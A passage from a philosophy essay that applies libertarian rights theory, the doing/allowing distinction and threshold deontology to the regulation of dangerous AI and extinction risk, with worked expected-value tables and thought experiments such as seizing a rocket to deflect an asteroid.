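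In *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, Steiker accepts that governments are special agents when they regulate industry but denies that this carries over to punishment. Executioners kill on purpose, whereas a government without the death penalty only knows that murderers will kill some people it might have saved. Steiker gives the example of a mother who fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend. The mother is guilty of a serious crime if she knew he would kill the child, and of a worse one if she wanted him to. Steiker adds that a punishment can be unjust in ways that other killings are not, for instance by being disproportionate to the crime.

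Her reply protects some people in the AI case better than others. She grants most of the argument as it applies to regulation, such as a ban on training, but a twenty-year sentence for breaking that ban is punishment. Her distinction also rules out murdering the engineers' children, but it gives the cleaner little protection, as does the doctrine of double effect.

In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee doubts that the distinction settles the matter even for punishment. Suppose only twenty of Picasso's paintings survive. A thief has nineteen and will take them out on a yacht in a storm unless the owner of the twentieth destroys it. Destroying a painting on purpose is worse than being careless with one, but destroying one may still be the right way to save nineteen. Similarly, a purposeful killing might be worse than a murder the state fails to prevent, and still be worth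 committing to prevent ten murders. A deontologist can answer that a painting has no claim against its owner, but a person the state kills does have a claim against it. This is a good answer, but it relies on treating rights as limits, not on how much worse one kind of killing is than another.

Lee also thinks that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. After Congress repealed the national speed limits in 1995, one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next decade to the repeal. On their reasoning, Lee says, the government killed those people, and there would be a strong case that it must set an absurdly low limit. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that fast travel has benefits, since they allow a government to build a highway even though some workers will die building it. A state that only minimized violations could not give this reply. If it counted road deaths as violations,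 it would give no weight to the convenience of driving.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Sunstein and Vermeule direct their argument at the distinction between acts and omissions. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* defends a different distinction, between doing harm and allowing it. If a driver's car has mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian, she has to turn the wheel to avoid killing him, but if she sits still and hits him, she has killed him. Similarly, a government may have to hire monitors and train its police to avoid torturing anyone, but torture is still something it does, while a private murder is something it allows. Officials act under both Package A and Package B, but they execute people only under B.

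Fewer people would die under B, but this does not show that the government kills those who die under A. Suppose you accidentally trip a traveller at an airport. She misses her flight, and a stranger murders her while she waits for the next one. She would have lived if you had not tripped her, but you did not kill her. Banks, churches and sports clubs affect who gets murdered in similar ways every day, and nobody holds them responsible. It is also not enough that the agent works for the state. Most people think a police officer on duty may not run over a man who has fallen in the road, even if that is the only way to reach five drowning people.

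One objection is that a state, unlike a stranger, owes its citizens protection. Lee tests this with a variation on the novel *Sophie's Choice*. A prison guard offers to free five children if Sophie shoots a prisoner named Bruno. If the children are strangers, perhaps she must refuse. If they are her own children, and Bruno murdered her husband and escaped punishment, it is much less clear that she must refuse. Lee concludes that the distinction between doing and allowing is weaker when the agent has a duty to protect the people in danger.

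*Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that a duty to protect someone is also a reason not to harm them. A bodyguard who punches her employer fails in her job, just as she would if she let someone else punch him. So a state's special duty to its citizens strengthens both its reason to protect them and its reason not to harm them. Lee rejects this in a footnote, arguing that someone who steals from a creditor breaks the duty not to steal but has not yet failed to repay the debt. The bodyguard seems the better comparison, because a state owes its citizens safety, and an official who kills one of them takes that away.

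The cleaner is not a citizen of the state that fires the missile, so the state's special duties favour the people it would save. But a state cannot expand its right to kill her by promising to protect someone else, just as Sophie could not gain a right to shoot a stranger by taking a job as a bodyguard.

A better argument for a difference starts from the state's monopoly on force. If someone ties your hands while an attacker hits you with a baseball bat, the person who tied them is partly responsible for your broken legs. A state that stops people from breaking into a laboratory and switching off a dangerous AI system might likewise share responsibility for what the system does. One reply is that the state restricts everybody fairly, to make each person safer, and so wrongs nobody. This assumes that the state protects people better than they could protect themselves. If officials guarded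 a laboratory that endangered the whole town and did nothing about the danger, they would be like the person who ties your hands.

Even then, the state would not be free to minimize violations. Suppose the five people are drowning because you gave a villain the harpoon that sank their raft. You have an especially strong duty to rescue them, but you still may not run over the man in the road to reach them. Similarly, officials who have stopped citizens from defending themselves have more reason to stop the developer, but they still may not kill the cleaner.

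Nozick thinks that a state, of all agents, has the least right to sacrifice one person for others. He would also dispute how Sunstein and Vermeule describe the law. They say that a court that refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's home is acting, because it gives the factory a right to pollute. On Nozick's view, the neighbour had her rights before there were any courts. She may blame a court that turns her away for leaving her right unenforced, as the poor may blame the ultraminimal state, but the factory owner is the one who violates that right.

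Lee reaches a similar conclusion without natural rights. A parent sends a child to summer camp on condition that the staff ask permission before giving the child medicine, except in an emergency. Even when the child would be better off if they did not wait, the staff cannot cite their duty of care as a reason to ignore the condition, since they have charge of the child only because they accepted it. A state, Lee argues, likewise holds its power to punish on condition that it respects limits such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. People could agree to change the limits, so officials who want wider powers over AI may ask for them, but may not take them on the grounds that more people would be safe.

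I think these replies succeed against the claim that a state must minimize violations because it is a state. They do not show that minimizing is wrong in itself, and they would not persuade someone who was already a utilitarian of rights.

### Adding the regulator to the count

A utilitarian of rights counts rights violations no matter who commits them, including those that a powerful regulator would commit or make possible. So she cannot support a regulation merely because it would prevent some killings.

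Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, gives what he considers the strongest argument against his own libertarian views. As technology advances, people can do more with it at less cost, and almost anything that does great good can also do great harm. Jets carry passengers cheaply across oceans, but terrorists have used them to kill thousands. If this trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everybody, cheaply and easily, and among eight billion people, someone will want to. So Huemer thinks that once such a technology exists, freedom to use it will end in extinction.

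Huemer considers three remedies. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but they may not foresee which ones those will be. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, the American defence secretary told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would build more missiles. The third is to watch everyone all the time, so that others can step in as soon as someone tries to destroy the world. Huemer ends by asking readers for a better idea.

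This danger differs from losing control of an AI system because it depends on somebody's decision to kill. Nozick's test of later decisions would protect nearly everyone Huemer wants to watch. A minimizer would ignore that protection, but she would care that constant surveillance infringes the privacy of eight billion people and that the watchers could use it against their enemies. Huemer says the monitoring should apply especially to government officials. One reader objected that states have been the best means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this leaves the danger from crazy individuals unsolved. He is right, but his remedy requires someone to run the monitoring, and he does not explain who could stop them if they abused it.

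Economic incentives may also make governments bad at the job. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues against trusting them to manage the danger because, as one of his readers summarized it, politicians aren't interested in anything beyond their borders and terms of office. Tabarrok thinks firms are better at looking ahead. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell. He grants that firms' incentives are also badly wrong in important ways.

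The farmer is a poor model for AI developers, since he bears the cost of ruining his soil and they would bear only a tiny share of the cost of a catastrophe. Dean Ball makes this point in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. If someone used an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he values at $800 billion, would go bankrupt long before it paid for it all. It therefore has little financial reason to reduce damage beyond what it could pay.

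Ball calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and opposes almost all regulation of AI, including pauses and bans. He doubts that AI will kill everyone, but he fears that people will use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He is equally afraid that national-security officials will try to keep the most capable systems for themselves, and he sees the dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War as an early sign of this. Since he expects the state to intervene anyway, he wants private institutions to stand between it and the developers, with enough oversight to be useful but not enough for officials to take over. This raises the question of who would stop the companies from controlling those institutions. Still, his argument corrects the common mistake of comparing regulation with a future in which the state leaves AI alone.

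Regulation might even make extinction more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of four invented stories about how this could happen:

- A safety researcher worries about a new model's abilities, but her manager makes her spend her time on its trouble recognising tattooed faces, because an outdated rule requires it.
- Regulators approve huge computing projects by defence contractors and refuse a harmless experiment meant to show how AI systems work.
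- The United States bans advanced AI, and the research moves to countries that care less about safety.
- A licensing law shuts down small competitors, and a few companies end up running much of the country.

In the last story, the companies hand out food and enforce the peace, so regulation has also given new people the power to violate rights. Invented stories cannot show how likely any of this is. The paper gives one real example, an American environmental law with exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but leave out many similar renewable ones.

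Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly because he feared that regulation would spare the biggest companies, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know how badly it can go but think the world is in even more danger without it. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that heavy regulation might cause a catastrophe, through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. He added that people who think everyone is doomed should be especially careful not to make things worse, because their best hope is that they are mistaken.

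### A sum with three unknowns

Let e be the amount by which a regulation reduces the chance of extinction. Let a be the amount by which it increases the chance that someone uses the new powers to oppress people. Let s be the weight of what the oppressors would do to each person, on a scale where killing that person counts as 1. Assume for now that the oppression would be worldwide and that every death in an extinction is a violation. With eight billion people alive, the regulation prevents e × 8 billion killings in expectation and adds the equivalent of a × s × 8 billion. It therefore lowers the total when

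e > a × s.

This leaves out the developers who lose their work, since a few hundred thousand restrictions hardly affect sums of this size.

| Case | e | a | s | Killings prevented | Equivalent killings added | Lower total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 5% | 0.1 | 80 million | 40 million | Yes |
| The regulation does less good | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1 | 8 million | 40 million | No |
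| Oppression is likelier | 1% | 20% | 0.1 | 80 million | 160 million | No |
| Oppression is worse | 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 80 million | 200 million | No |

The figures are only illustrations, but changing any one of them reverses the verdict, as does changing the number of people under the regulator's power. If the oppression could reach only the 340 million people of the United States, the regulation would lower the total in all four cases. But a law confined to one country would also do less to prevent extinction if developers elsewhere carried on.

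The evidence for e is mostly indirect. A regulation cannot remove more danger than there is, so the published estimates of extinction risk set a ceiling. In the starting case, a regulation has to remove at least half a percentage point. Even a perfect regulation could not do that on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, whereas on the AI researchers' median of 5% it would only have to remove a tenth of the danger. The exchange under Tabarrok's essay offers guesses about how much a real measure would remove. Kokotajlo thought a one-year pause close to the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, put the whole danger at not much more than 10% and so doubted that any measure could do that much.

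This explains why Ngo thinks people who put the danger at 10% may no longer be allies of those who put it above 80%. Suppose heavy regulation made oppression 20 percentage points more likely and oppression had a weight of 0.5, so that e had to exceed 10 points. If the regulation removed a quarter of the danger, it would pass for someone who started at 80%, since e would be 20 points, but fail for someone who started at 10%, since e would be only 2.5.

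There is even less evidence for a. Ngo said only that the chance of regulation causing a catastrophe was "plausibly enough" to divide the two groups. History shows that states can commit enormous crimes, but not how often a safety regulator turns into a tyranny. It isn't even clear whether a is positive or negative. One participant, Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under totalitarianism, thinks that advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely and supports a pause partly for that reason. If he is right, a pause lowers both dangers, and a minimizer should support it whatever value she gives to s.

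No experiment could measure s, since it is a moral weight, and people disagree about it sharply. One reader preferred extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state and suspected that those pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. Another replied that those pushing for extinction had no experience of that either. A utilitarian of rights counts a violation the same whoever commits it, so she cannot use the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer as a reason to weight a state's own wrongs ten times as heavily as those it fails to prevent. In the starting case, that weighting would raise s from 0.1 to 1 and count against the regulation. She could use the maxim only if convicting an innocent person were about ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go free for some reason other than who commits the wrong.

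The length of the oppression also matters. Extinction would end the count at about eight billion killings, since people who never exist have no rights to violate, but a permanent tyranny would oppress each new generation. Huemer assumes a steady population of eight billion and lives of 80 years, so 100 million people are born each year. If oppressing someone counts as a tenth of a killing, a worldwide tyranny would start at the equivalent of 800 million killings, add 10 million a year, and overtake extinction after about 720 years. A minimizer of violations would then have to prefer that everyone die now. Few people would accept this, which is more a reason to doubt the theory than to oppose regulation.

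The theory also leaves out a harm that many people would put first. Barnett noted that about 0.7% of people die each year, and that a pause might delay AI that could save some of them. He therefore thought a year's pause was worthwhile only if it reduced the danger by more than 0.7 percentage points. The people who die each year number 56 million, but old age and disease violate nobody's rights, so none of these deaths counts as a violation.

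Someone who does want to minimize violations cannot simply choose the regulation that adds least to anybody's power. Kokotajlo's most modest proposal was to require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals and limits the systems should have, and why the company believes they have them. Suppose this reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 points and increased the chance of oppression by 0.1 points. In expectation, it would prevent 8 million killings and add the equivalent of 800,000, for a net gain of about 7 million. The regulation in the starting case has a net gain of 40 million, so a minimizer should prefer it despite the greater risk of tyranny. If that regulation raised the chance of oppression by ten points instead of five, it would have no net gain, and she should choose the reporting rule.

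## What a catastrophe exception would add

A utilitarian of rights adds up violations in the same way whether two lives are at stake or eight billion. People who think she is wrong when two lives are at stake may still doubt that officials must respect every right even if everyone on earth dies. A *catastrophe exception* is a compromise for them, under which side constraints hold in ordinary life but give way once an infringement would avert a vast enough harm. The *threshold* is the amount of averted harm at which they give way. In a footnote on page 30 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick left open whether there is such an exception and what a theory containing one would look like, saying he hoped largely to avoid the question.

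Moral philosophers call this compromise threshold deontology, or moderate deontology. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) summarizes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version. On Moore's view, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, even if the outcome would be better. But the act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough people, especially when it averts a horror rather than merely making people better off.

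### What only an exception can justify

A catastrophe exception permits infringing a right when doing so would avert enough harm, whatever the source of the harm. It differs from the right to use defensive force, because officials who use force against a liable attacker override no right, since he has no right that they leave him alone. It also differs from a utilitarianism of rights, which permits overriding rights but has no threshold and counts only rights violations.

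Suppose an asteroid is going to hit the earth and kill everyone. Only one rocket could deflect it, and its owner refuses to lend it or sell it at any price. The table compares seizing her rocket with three other acts.

| Act | Do side constraints alone permit it? | Does a utilitarianism of rights? | Do side constraints with an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one innocent person to prevent two killings | No | Yes | No |
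| Kill one innocent person to prevent a billion killings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shoot a man who is about to set off a doomsday machine he has built | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the exception plays no part |
| Seize an innocent person's rocket to deflect an asteroid | No | No | Yes |

Both the utilitarian of rights and the strict libertarian reject seizing the rocket. An asteroid, like McMahan's boulder, cannot violate a right, so the eight billion deaths would not count as violations, but the seizure would. The owner is not liable to have her rocket taken, because she did not send the asteroid and libertarians think nobody owes strangers the use of her property. Among the views in the table, only those with a catastrophe exception can justify taking the rocket.

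Appealing to consent doesn't get round this, because officials have asked the rocket's owner and she has said no. Warren allows that hypothetical consent sometimes counts when real consent is impossible, as when a doctor treats a passenger who has passed out on a plane. If the owner were out of reach on a mountain, officials could say that she would surely agree.

Thomson would permit the seizure without appealing to catastrophe, since she thinks rescuers may break open a stranger's box to save one child. Most people agree with her about the box, but hardly anyone thinks the rescuers may kill the owner to save one child. This suggests that the threshold depends on which right is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every constraint, from a sliding scale, on which graver wrongs have higher thresholds,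 so that stepping on a baby takes more to justify than stepping on a snail. A libertarian who would take the rocket but leave the box shut needs a high threshold even for small infringements of property, and she has to explain why the rescuers should let the child die rather than break the lock.

### Professor Evil and bounded rights

Warren writes the exception into a principle called *bounded absolute rights*. Interfering with someone's person or property without consent is always wrong if three conditions hold: consent was possible, no moral catastrophe is imminent, and the purpose is not to avoid another such interference. If any condition fails, the principle neither forbids the act nor declares it permissible. Warren does not endorse the principle but uses it to show that Nozick's state would be unjustified even if libertarians granted all these qualifications.

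The condition about avoiding other interference is meant for cases like cutting across a corner of a neighbour's land when that is the only way to escape an axe murderer. The trespass is tiny compared with the murder. But the condition sets no limit on the size of the infringement, so it also lifts the absolute prohibition on Ruth murdering the sixth person to avoid five other murders. A libertarian has to restrict it to small infringements or drop it. Warren is sceptical of it, and a defender of side constraints should be too, since it comes close to a utilitarianism of rights.

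Warren's example of a catastrophe is Professor Evil's reality-destroying machine. If Professor Evil is reaching for the button, officials need neither condition to stop him, because he is an aggressor. Warren accepts this in a footnote, where he suggests that the notion of an aggressive action covers much of what a catastrophe exception would cover. Officials also need neither condition if the machine might go off by accident, since they may then stop him as they would stop any dangerous experiment.

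A catastrophe exception matters only if the professor's machine cannot go off by itself and he has no plan to use it. Even then, Warren's condition about catastrophe may not help. A catastrophe that nobody has decided to cause is hardly imminent, and by the time it is imminent, the professor has become an aggressor. The condition about avoiding other interference gives a stronger reason to take the machine, since taking it is a small wrong compared with destroying reality. But that condition would equally support disarming any gun owner who might one day turn violent, which Nozick's test of later decisions rules out. To justify taking the idle machine but not the guns, a libertarian needs an exception for catastrophes that are merely possible.

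An exception for imminent catastrophe makes more difference when the danger does not come from the person whose rights officials would infringe, as with the asteroid. In Warren's example, Martian blackmailers will destroy the world unless someone tortures an innocent child. Warren thinks that torturing the child would still be wrong, but other libertarians disagree. The blog post *Arneson vs. Nozick on Libertarian Rights* supposes a choice between torturing one innocent person to death and letting everyone else on earth die. Its author doubts that Nozick, or any rational person, would let some seven billion people die.

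### The case for a threshold

Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". An absolute rule against killing the innocent would forbid one killing even if nothing else could prevent the end of all sentient life in the universe, which Emet finds implausible. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, gives a smaller case. Nuclear devices are about to kill everybody between Washington and Boston, and a man called Janik can disarm them only with a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, who will die if Janik removes it. Many people who would forbid a surgeon to kill one patient to save five others would let Janik remove the detonator.

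These cases bear on the philosopher Richard Arneson's argument, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, that Nozick overstates people's protection against sacrifice. Nozick's examples cannot show that this protection is absolute. The rule against framing an innocent man to appease a mob is as consistent with a constraint with a high threshold as with an absolute one. Only extreme cases can distinguish the two, and in those most people's judgements favour the threshold.

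Some philosophers have tried to avoid the choice. Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider violating a moral norm to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought such situations lie beyond morality, so when we face them we simply act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both replies as evasions. These replies would be especially unhelpful to a state, which has to tell its police and soldiers beforehand what they may do.

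A libertarian might instead build the exception into the right itself. On this view, the rocket's owner never had a right to keep it while an asteroid was approaching, so the officials override no right by taking it. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, calls a right of this sort *resultant*, because it is the verdict reached after weighing everything relevant. A *contributory* right, by contrast, is a weighty reason that usually decides a question but that other reasons can outweigh. He thinks people use both ideas, and that a moderate deontologist needs the contributory one. The rocket case supports this, because if the owner had no right to keep the rocket, the officials would owe her nothing afterwards, and surely they would owe her a great deal.

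Arneson calls Nozick's remark about catastrophe a "wily footnote". The blog post's author complains that Arneson then attacks Nozick as if the constraints in his theory had no exceptions, and thinks libertarians lose "virtually nothing" by admitting one, because a very strong presumption in favour of rights would still rule out almost all redistribution of wealth.

The asteroid case suggests that libertarians would have to concede more. If deaths that violate nobody's rights can trigger an exception, so can deaths from disease. With a threshold of a million lives, a state that is allowed to seize a rocket might also be allowed to tax people to fight malaria and cancer for as long as those diseases last. Nozick wrote his book to oppose that kind of state. A libertarian could limit the exception to sudden events, but someone who dies of malaria loses as much as someone killed by an asteroid.

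She could also limit the exception to extinction, and say that the end of humanity is worse than any number of deaths that leave survivors. But if the extra loss is that future people would never be born, the same loss would occur if everyone freely chose not to have children, and the exception might allow a state to force people to have them. If she counts only what happens to the living, extinction is just the largest possible number of deaths, and it is hard to see why the threshold should be exactly there.

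### The case against

Alexander's main objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontology, is that any threshold is arbitrary. If someone may torture an innocent person to save a thousand lives, it is unclear why the threshold should not be nine hundred or two thousand. A legislature can set the voting age at eighteen without claiming that anything important happens on that birthday. But libertarians think natural rights do not depend on what a legislature chooses, so they face much the same problem as Nozick, who could find no principled limit on risk.

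Alexander also points out odd results near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives, and 999 miners will drown unless a rescuer kills an innocent person. He may not kill. But if he first pushes a passer-by into the mine, a thousand people are in danger, and killing the innocent person to save them all seems to become permissible, though one person dies either way. A defender can reply that a danger someone creates in order to reach the threshold does not count. That rules out the rescuer's push, but officials could also reach the threshold by waiting. If the danger from an AI project is slightly too small to let them seize the property of innocent people, they have a reason to let the danger grow.

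Another problem is how to reason once the threshold has been passed. If only consequences matter from then on, officials may kill any number of innocent people to save a slightly larger number. This would again permit murdering the engineers' children. To prevent this, a defender can require every killing to meet the threshold on its own, say by saving at least a million lives. But removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction saves eight million expected lives, so even this rule would permit up to eight murders if no gentler means would work.

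The rule also looks a lot like consequentialism with extra weight on one's own acts, as if a killing by the officials counted a million times as much as a death they failed to prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry accepts that the sliding scale can perhaps be shown to give the same verdicts as such a theory. If so, a defender of the rule could no longer claim that rights work in an entirely different way from goals, though that would not make the rule false.

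Johnson thinks a difference remains, in answer to Alexander's complaint that, past the threshold, people whose sacrifice would save others become "expendable resources". She compares Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik can save 10,001 people, but only by killing the bystander, so each act saves 10,000 lives on balance. We admire Claudia if she is proud and excited, but if Janik is excited, something is wrong with him. He should hesitate, grieve and try to make amends. Johnson borrows the philosopher Stephen de Wijze's term *tragic-remorse* for what Janik should feel, and takes it as evidence that the constraint still binds him although he is right to infringe it.

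This answers the charge that the theory treats the bystander as a mere resource, and it fits Thomson's view that rescuers owe the owner of the box something. But Janik would still not know how many lives are enough. It also would not satisfy Saul Smilansky, who suspects that a moderate deontologist is at best mixing two theories and at worst a consequentialist with one very weighty reason. Cook replies that the theory is properly deontological because constraints have primacy in it.

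### When the catastrophe is only probable

Nobody knows that a given AI system will kill everyone, and astronomers might be unsure whether an asteroid will hit. If an exception required certainty, officials could never use it. The obvious alternative is to multiply the harm by its probability. Let e be the amount by which an infringement reduces the chance of extinction, and T the threshold in lives. With eight billion people alive, the exception applies when

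e × 8 billion ≥ T.

| Threshold in lives (T) | Reduction in the chance of extinction needed (e) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 80 |

The relevant quantity is how much an act reduces the danger, not the whole danger. If an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the earth and the rocket has a 50% chance of deflecting it, seizing the rocket lowers the chance of impact by five percentage points.

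With a low threshold, the exception would apply all the time. For example, a stranger might phone a government, claim to speak for the Martians and demand that it torture a child. The claim would almost certainly be a lie, but if officials thought there was a one in eight million chance that obeying would save the world, a threshold of a thousand expected lives would permit the torture. Anyone willing to make wild threats could then get officials to infringe other people's rights.

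A natural remedy is to ignore catastrophes below a minimum probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally, partly because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose three faults each have a 0.5% chance of setting off an abandoned doomsday machine, and the officials ignore anything below 1%. They must ignore all three faults if they consider them separately, but they may act if they consider the total chance that the machine will go off, which is about 1.5%.

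A safer exception would require a higher probability of catastrophe for a more serious infringement. Officials might take the rocket on a 1% chance that the asteroid will hit, since they can pay the owner if it misses. Nobody can compensate a child who has died under torture, so a libertarian who accepts any exception for torture could demand near certainty. Libertarians would still have to choose where to draw the lines, and they would give up the simple sum, but a telephone call could not justify torture.

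### Which AI measures would need it

A ban on a training run needs no catastrophe exception if the run exposes people to a risk that nobody has a right to impose. An exception could justify extending the ban to harmless developers, but a libertarian who thinks that rights depend on the evidence can justify this without an exception.

The program that sorts medical scans is a harder case, because the deaths it causes violate nobody's rights unless Thomson is right about threats without fault. Suppose officials learn of the danger after the program has spread to thousands of computers. They can order the laboratory to stop, because anyone who carries on after the warning is no longer innocent. They can probably also wipe the infected computers. The owners resemble Nozick's falling man, since they did not choose to have their property endanger people.

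But suppose they can stop the program only by cutting off electricity to the whole region. Most of the people who lose power own nothing dangerous. They are in the position of the woman with the rocket, except that many of them are not refusing anything. A utilitarian of rights would oppose the power cut, since it would add violations and prevent none. Only a catastrophe exception could justify it, and whether it does depends on the threshold. If the program would kill 5,000 people, a libertarian who reserves the exception for extinction has to leave the power on.

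Cutting the power might also kill people in hospitals, and bombing an illegal data centre might kill the cleaner. With a threshold of a million lives for each person killed, officials could bomb the data centre and kill the cleaner if that reduced the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000. Superforecasters put the whole danger at 0.38%, so even a strike that eliminated it could be justified only if it killed no more than about thirty people. A developer could therefore protect itself by opening a nursery for forty children on the site. On the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, the nursery would need more than 400 children. A defender of the sliding scale has to do these unpleasant calculations, while a strict libertarian can avoid them by letting the training run finish.

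Inspecting innocent chip owners and taxing people to pay for the inspections are much smaller infringements, so the sliding scale would permit them at far lower levels of danger. But the danger from AI might last for generations, whereas an asteroid either hits or misses. A tax that a state collects every year under an emergency exception is hard to distinguish from an ordinary tax. A libertarian could insist that such powers end when the danger does, but she would have to accept them until then.

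Officials who rely on the exception must also count deaths from disease, which someone who aims only to minimize violations may ignore. If a pause in AI development delayed cures, as Matthew Barnett warns it might, officials would have to subtract the lives lost to the delay from the lives the pause would save before comparing the result with any threshold.
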